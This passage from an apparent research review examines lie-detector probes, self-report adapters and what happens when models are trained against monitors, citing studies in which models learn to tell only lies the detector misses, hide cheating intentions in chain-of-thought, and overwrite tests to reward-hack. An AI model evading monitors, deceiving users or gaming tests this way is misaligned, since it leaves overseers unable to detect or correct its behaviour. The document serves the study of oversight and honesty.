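One experiment lacks such a control. Shenoy and colleagues trained new adapters on two AuditBench models to see whether the models would report a habit they already had. The models did so in 8% and 10% of responses, compared with none before. But one of the habits, giving Anthropic researchers nothing but praise, is among those that Llama falsely claims to have. Training an adapter in the same way on a model without the habit would show how many of these reports were made up.

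Other methods have done better when there was nothing to confess. After self-report fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 falsely claimed a secret objective in at most 1% of cases. OpenAI's confession training made little difference when the model had behaved well, and the model usually said it had behaved well or didn't raise the subject. Dietz and colleagues' best adapter did not flag 95.3% of clean answers from a model trained to exploit biases, so it wasn't simply flagging every answer from that model.

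The details of a model's confession can be better evidence than the fact that it confessed. In its reviews, the auditing-game model named specific invented biases, such as a preference for answers that mention countries' populations. When Dietz and colleagues switched on the adapter in an empty conversation and asked the model about itself, it described asking for tips in German and giving excessive compliments in Chinese. The adapter's training examples contained none of these biases, so the details must have come from what the test model had learned. But the researchers give these only as examples and don't report how many of the habits it listed were wrong.

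Very small adapters provide similar evidence. On Qwen3-14B, adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations at a single layer made correct reports 2.38 times as frequent as with no adapter. The list is the same for every fine-tuned model, so it can't supply a different description for each one, and the specific information must already be in the models. However, adding the list could also make the models more willing to make things up.

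Auditors can check many confessions by testing for the behaviour. If a model reports that it asks for tips in German conversations, they can talk to it in German. Shenoy and colleagues also trained an adapter to answer whether a model has a given behaviour, and it was right more than 90% of the time. Developers can therefore train adapters to deny false accusations as well as to confess. Both the check and the training require people to have another way of establishing the truth. If a model confesses that its cameras are showing a false picture, and nobody can find the tampering, the main reason to believe it is its record on habits that people could check.

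## What happens when the main model is trained against the reporter?

In most of the methods so far, the main model's weights stayed fixed while a reporter learned to read it. Developers with a working lie detector may also want to use it to make the main model honest, for instance by penalising every answer it flags. Training then favours any change that reduces the number of flags. The model could stop lying, or it could keep lying in ways that the detector misses. Both changes avoid the penalty, so the flags don't determine which one training will produce, just as ARC's labels couldn't separate the direct translator from the human simulator.

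The danger depends on how developers use the detector:

- **Monitoring:** the detector flags suspicious answers, but its verdicts never affect training.
- **Labelling:** the detector helps people decide which of two existing answers is better, and the main model learns from their choices.
- **Reward:** the detector scores the answers that the main model writes during training, and the score becomes part of the reward.

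### Keeping the detector out of training

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should never train a model on the verdict of a tool they use to find misbehaviour, because this teaches the model to defeat the tool. They would then lose the ability to see what the model is doing when they most need it.

Using a detector only for monitoring removes this pressure, but the detector can still stop working when other training changes the model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an experiment on four models in which reinforcement learning did not use the probe. Afterwards, the probe's average AUROC on unfamiliar subjects was 0.376, which is worse than guessing.

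A model can still represent the truth when a probe scores this low. If a question has only two possible answers, the probe may learn to track the answer the model is supposed to give, which is true when the model is honest and false when it lies. The paper's new probes, trained on both honest and deceptive cases, scored a perfect 1.000 at the final layer, where probes trained only on honest cases scored near zero. The new probes also worked on a model that had learned from rewards to answer falsely in every deceptive trial.

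After the main model is trained further, a probe sometimes needs only a new threshold. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies models that learn to bluff when a problem can't be solved from the information given. The researchers trained a probe on the original model to recognise solvable problems, with a positive score meaning "solvable", then applied it unchanged to ten models that had learned to bluff. Unsolvable problems now averaged +2 to +13, so the probe would typically have misclassified them as solvable. But solvable problems averaged +22 to +27, and the AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.99, so a higher threshold would have restored most of the probe's accuracy.

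### A lie detector that helps label the data

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested what happens when a lie detector influences the training labels. They assume that a developer has cheap labellers, who prefer a pleasing lie if they don't notice that it's false, and expensive labellers, who check the facts. The detector decides which answers go to the expensive labellers.

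This can save a lot of money. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 answers are lies, and the detector flags 80% of the lies and 1% of the truthful answers. The expensive labellers then check 1,790 answers and find 800 lies. If they checked the same number at random, they would find about 18. (The developer must also pay for the labelled lies needed to train the detector, which are expensive to collect when lies are rare.)

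Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a fault in an entertainment app has led it to recommend unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks the app's AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident. The deceptive one denies it and adds that use of the app has risen by 12%. Every deceptive answer contradicts something in the model's instructions, so it is clear which answer is the lie.

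The experiment went as follows:

1. The researchers trained a linear probe on 5% of the examples, using the correct labels. It read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of each answer.
2. They ran the probe on the other examples and gave each answer a reward: 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie.
3. A simulated labeller chose one answer from each pair, usually the one with the higher reward.
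4. The main model learned from these choices.
5. GPT-4o judged how often the trained model deceived users on new questions. In a separate check, it agreed with human judges 91% of the time.

If the lie has reward $R_d$ and the truth has reward $R_t$, the labeller chooses the lie with probability

$$\frac{e^{R_d}}{e^{R_d}+e^{R_t}}.$$

The labeller prefers an undetected lie to the truth with probability $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or 73%, as the paper reports. For a detected lie, the paper reports 5%, but its formula gives $e^{-1}/(e^{-1}+e^{1})$, or about 12%. The rewards differ by 2, and they would have to differ by 3 to give 5%. The labeller strongly prefers the truth to a detected lie in either case, but if the experiment followed the formula, the labeller preferred the lie more than twice as often as the paper states.

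The researchers compared two training algorithms. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the main model directly on the labelled pairs, making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. It is "off-policy", meaning the model doesn't learn from its own answers. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) first trains a reward model to predict the labeller's preferences. The main model then writes eight answers to each question, and training reinforces the ones that the reward model scores highest. The lie detector never scores these new answers, so it affects GRPO only through the reward model.

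The researchers varied the detector's true positive rate, the share of lies it flags, by moving its threshold. When this rate was below about 70%, models trained with GRPO deceived users in over 85% of their answers. Models trained with DPO deceived users in under 25% of their answers at realistic true positive rates. The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 questions. Its third column gives the average reward for the lies in the dataset, where a truthful answer earns 1.

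| Algorithm | Lies flagged during labelling | Average reward for a lie | Lies told after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 15% |

### Why lying can win when the average lie loses

If the detector catches a lie with probability $p$, the average reward for lying is

$$2(1-p) + (-1)p = 2 - 3p.$$

This is higher than the reward of 1 for the truth only if $p$ is below one third. GRPO's usual reward model is trained on the labeller's choices instead of these numbers, but the threshold is similar. If the reward model couldn't distinguish detected lies from undetected ones, it would score lies higher than the truth only when the labeller chose them more than half the time, which happens when $p$ is below about 38%.

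Cundy and Gleave's detector caught about 50% to 60% of lies even at its strictest threshold, so they couldn't set the true positive rate any lower. In all their experiments, a model that couldn't choose which lies to tell would therefore have earned less reward on average by lying than by being honest. Yet GRPO often produced models that lied almost all the time.

The likely explanation is that training selects the lies that the detector misses. The true positive rate is an average over the lies in the dataset, and some lies are much easier to detect than others. If three quarters of the lies are clumsy and have a 90% chance of detection, and one quarter are subtle and have a 10% chance, the overall rate is 70%.

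| Answer | Chance of detection | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsy lie | 90% | −0.7 |
| Subtle lie | 10% | 1.7 |
| All lies together | 70% | −0.1 |
| Truth | – | 1 |

GRPO makes subtle lies more common because they get more reward than the truth, and makes clumsy lies rarer. Eventually the model tells only subtle lies, and the detector catches 10% of its lies instead of 70%. This can happen without the model knowing that the detector exists or intending to deceive it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for measuring how strongly reinforcement learning makes some traits more common than others.

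For this to happen, the reward model has to identify which lies the detector will miss. Cundy and Gleave measured this with a second version of the reward model, which learned the rewards of 2, 1 and −1 directly. When the detector caught about 60% of lies, this reward model identified about 80% of the detected lies and 70% of the undetected ones.

Out of 100 lies, the detector would catch 60 and miss 40. The reward model would correctly label 28 of the 40 as undetected, and would wrongly label at most 12 of the 60 as undetected. If the main model told only the lies labeled undetected, at least 70% of them would go undetected, so its average reward would be at least 2 − 3 × 0.3 = 1.1. This is slightly more than it would earn by telling the truth, even though the reward model's selection is imperfect.

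The detector's scores also fit this explanation. For the model that lied 93% of the time, almost every answer scored just low enough to avoid a flag, but many still scored much higher than truthful answers do. A lower threshold would have caught many of these lies but also caused more false alarms. Developers could therefore treat an unusually large number of answers just below the threshold as a sign that training has taught the model to avoid detection.

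### Detector accuracy, exploration and the KL penalty

Cundy and Gleave identify three things that developers can control to make honesty more likely.

When the detector's true positive rate was above 90%, GRPO produced mostly honest models at every size tested, from 1 to 8 billion parameters, even though an undetected lie still earned more reward than the truth. This seems to be partly because undetected lies became too rare for the reward model to learn what they have in common. When the detector caught 88% of lies, the second reward model recognised only about 35% of those the detector missed.

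A more capable reward model might learn the pattern from fewer examples. Cundy and Gleave say that with the usual reward model, training switched from producing deception to producing honesty when the detector caught around 60% of lies, although elsewhere they put the threshold at 70% or 75%. With the more capable reward model, it was around 75%. More capable AI systems may therefore need better detectors. But probes also tend to work better on larger models, with AUROC rising from 0.981 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.995 for a 70-billion-parameter one. The researchers couldn't tell which effect would matter more.

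A very sensitive detector also flags more truthful answers. In the main experiment this only wasted the expensive labellers' time, since they corrected the mistakes. Cundy and Gleave tried a cheaper version in which every flagged answer received −1 without a check. For 60,000 pairs of answers, with a detector that flags 80% of lies and 1% of truthful answers, this would save 48,600 checks. The results were similar when the detector caught a moderate share of lies, but deception started to rise again when it caught more than 90%. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the wrongly flagged answers may have given the reward model extra information about how the detector works.

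GRPO lets the model explore many answers and find those that get past the detector. DPO gives it only one truthful and one deceptive answer to each question, which makes it harder to learn what an undetected lie looks like. Labellers still prefer lies more often when the detector is weak, and the model can learn this preference from DPO. Deception did increase gradually as the detector's true positive rate fell. DPO usually produces somewhat less capable models than on-policy methods, so developers may have to give up some performance for safety.

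**The KL penalty.** GRPO also penalises the main model for moving away from a reference model $\pi_0$. In this experiment, the reference had learned to imitate the labeller's chosen answers but seldom lied. If $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, the best possible model gives answer $y$ a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference model tells an undetected lie once in 1,000 answers and otherwise tells the truth. An undetected lie gets 1 more unit of reward than the truth, which multiplies its odds by $e^{1/\beta}$.

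| $\beta$ | Increase in the odds of an undetected lie | Share of undetected lies in the best model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 times | 13% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 times | 96% |
| 0.05 | 485 million times | Almost 100% |

This limit assumes a perfect reward model and unlimited training, and real training may stop well short of it. The experiments showed an effect in the same direction. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong enough penalty brought deception close to zero. With $\beta$ below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and at the lowest values they all followed the same template. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, the penalty made much less difference.

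A KL penalty can preserve honesty only if the reference model is already honest. Developers also tend to use weak penalties when training reasoning models because they want the models to learn new ways of solving problems.

The experiment was also favourable to the detector because expensive labellers could check every lie against the model's instructions. If nobody can check a flagged answer, the developer has to either trust the detector or ignore it.

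### Putting the verdict into the reward

A detector that contributes directly to the reward gives the model feedback on every answer it tries, which can teach it to evade the detector. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used a detector that reads a model's chain of thought. When they penalised signs of cheating in the reasoning, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

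Google mistakenly applied a similar penalty, for taking shortcuts, to a model's written reasoning during a small training run that was not part of any production model, according to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheating that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

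If the 26% increase refers to how often the model cheated, for every 100 cases at the start there were 126 at the end, and the silent ones rose from 11 to 46. Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought cheating was becoming rarer. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

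In both cases the detector read text. Wong, Engels and Nanda also tested probes in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could cheat by overwriting the tests for its code, and penalised answers flagged by either a probe or a language model acting as a judge. With ordinary versions of both detectors, most runs still ended in cheating.

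The researchers also simulated detectors by taking the correct verdicts and reversing some at random. The model couldn't learn which cheats such a detector would miss, because its mistakes had no pattern. These runs followed the expected-reward arithmetic fairly well. Passing the tests earned 3, code that compiled earned 0.5, and a flag cost 3. With a detector that was right 90% of the time, cheating earned on average

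$$3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8.$$

An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time and had a 10% chance of a false flag, so it earned

$$0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25.$$

Simulated detectors that were right 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as real ones of the same or higher accuracy, both at preventing cheating and preserving the model's programming ability. This is good evidence for the selection explanation, because the simulated detectors, unlike the real ones, made errors that no model could predict. It also means that a detector's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work during training. Four judges did about equally well before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during it.

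Wong and colleagues also varied how strongly the detector affected training. Weak penalties didn't prevent cheating, since it was still rewarded overall despite an occasional penalty. Strong penalties were better at preventing it but made the model more likely to learn to avoid detection. In the most extreme setting, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave almost no correct answers.

Training can also change the activations that a probe reads. To measure this, the researchers ran the probe on the same text twice, once with the trained model's activations and once with the original model's. A lower score with the trained model's activations means that they have shifted in a way that makes cheating harder for the probe to detect. This happened when the researchers penalised flagged answers, but not when they left those answers out of training. However, leaving them out didn't stop the model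 from cheating in ways that the probe already missed, and it didn't help when the detector was a judge instead of a probe.

A model's good behaviour doesn't prove that the probe still works. Wong and colleagues trained a new probe on examples of cheating from three earlier runs and used it to penalise answers in further runs. The probe suppressed cheating, but in runs that presented the training examples in a new order, its score still dropped by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score of the ordinary probe, which had failed to prevent cheating, dropped by as much. The new probe's score stopped dropping only when the researchers repeated the three runs that had supplied its training data, which would seldom be affordable for a large model.

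The researchers had more success when they lowered the threshold for flagging, used easier problems, and used either a more capable judge or a probe that removed answers from training. On medical questions where the model could earn a partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, these changes reduced such agreement to the level seen without that incentive. In short biographies, where inventing facts earned more reward, the improved judge stopped the model from inventing facts, but the improved probe barely reduced the problem. All these tests used one small model and forms of cheating the researchers already knew about.

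### Scoring answers with a frozen copy

Developers can run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model instead of on the model being trained. The main model writes an answer, the copy processes the text, and the probe reads the copy's activations. Training can then affect the probe's output only by changing the words of the answer.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used this arrangement to train Gemma 3 12B to invent fewer facts. One pair of probes finds factual claims in an answer and estimates which are false. The model then keeps, withdraws or corrects each suspicious claim. Two more probes, reading the frozen copy, score the withdrawals and corrections, and their scores are the main part of the reward. A language model also checks that the text is readable and relevant. Using the probes for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated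 $344,000 for having Gemini 2.5 Pro check the facts online.

The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Most of the improvement came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it. Without these insertions, the trained model produced only 10% fewer false claims than the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, judged the results, so the improvement doesn't depend on the probes' scores. But Gemini had also labelled the probes' training data, so its mistakes could affect both the reward and the test.

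The researchers checked whether the model had satisfied the probes in other ways. It made as many claims per answer as before, about 63, so it hadn't simply become more cautious. When they used the reward probes to choose among the model's corrections, the chosen corrections were about equally successful whether the probes read the frozen copy or the trained model.

A frozen copy doesn't prevent selection, since Cundy and Gleave also applied their detector to the original model's activations. Different incentives may help explain the better result. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, an undetected lie received twice as much reward as the truth. In Prasad and colleagues' experiment, a false correction that fooled the probe received no more reward than a true one, so the model had less to gain from finding the probe's mistakes. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the intended behaviour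 was easier than fooling the probes, but warn that this could change with more training.

### Checking with a detector that training didn't use

After training against one detector, developers can test the model with another. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, used probes to train a model to produce less toxic text, then compared three safeguards: training against several probes at once, holding some probes back, and training new ones afterwards. Using a variety of probes had little practical benefit, because the information was still in the activations and a new probe trained on the finished model was highly accurate. To the researchers' surprise, DPO based on the probes preserved the probes' accuracy better than methods that used a classifier.

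Training a new toxicity probe is fairly easy because people can recognise toxic text. But a new lie detector needs correctly labelled examples of the trained model's lies, which people can't provide if the model now tells only lies they don't notice.

A detector that developers hold back from training may also share the weaknesses of the one they train against. In some of Wong and colleagues' runs, training against one judge reduced that judge's accuracy by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. If developers had used one of these for an independent check, it would have missed much of the same cheating. Researchers have also tried retraining detectors against an opponent that learns to get past them, but this has not yet made a detector robust.
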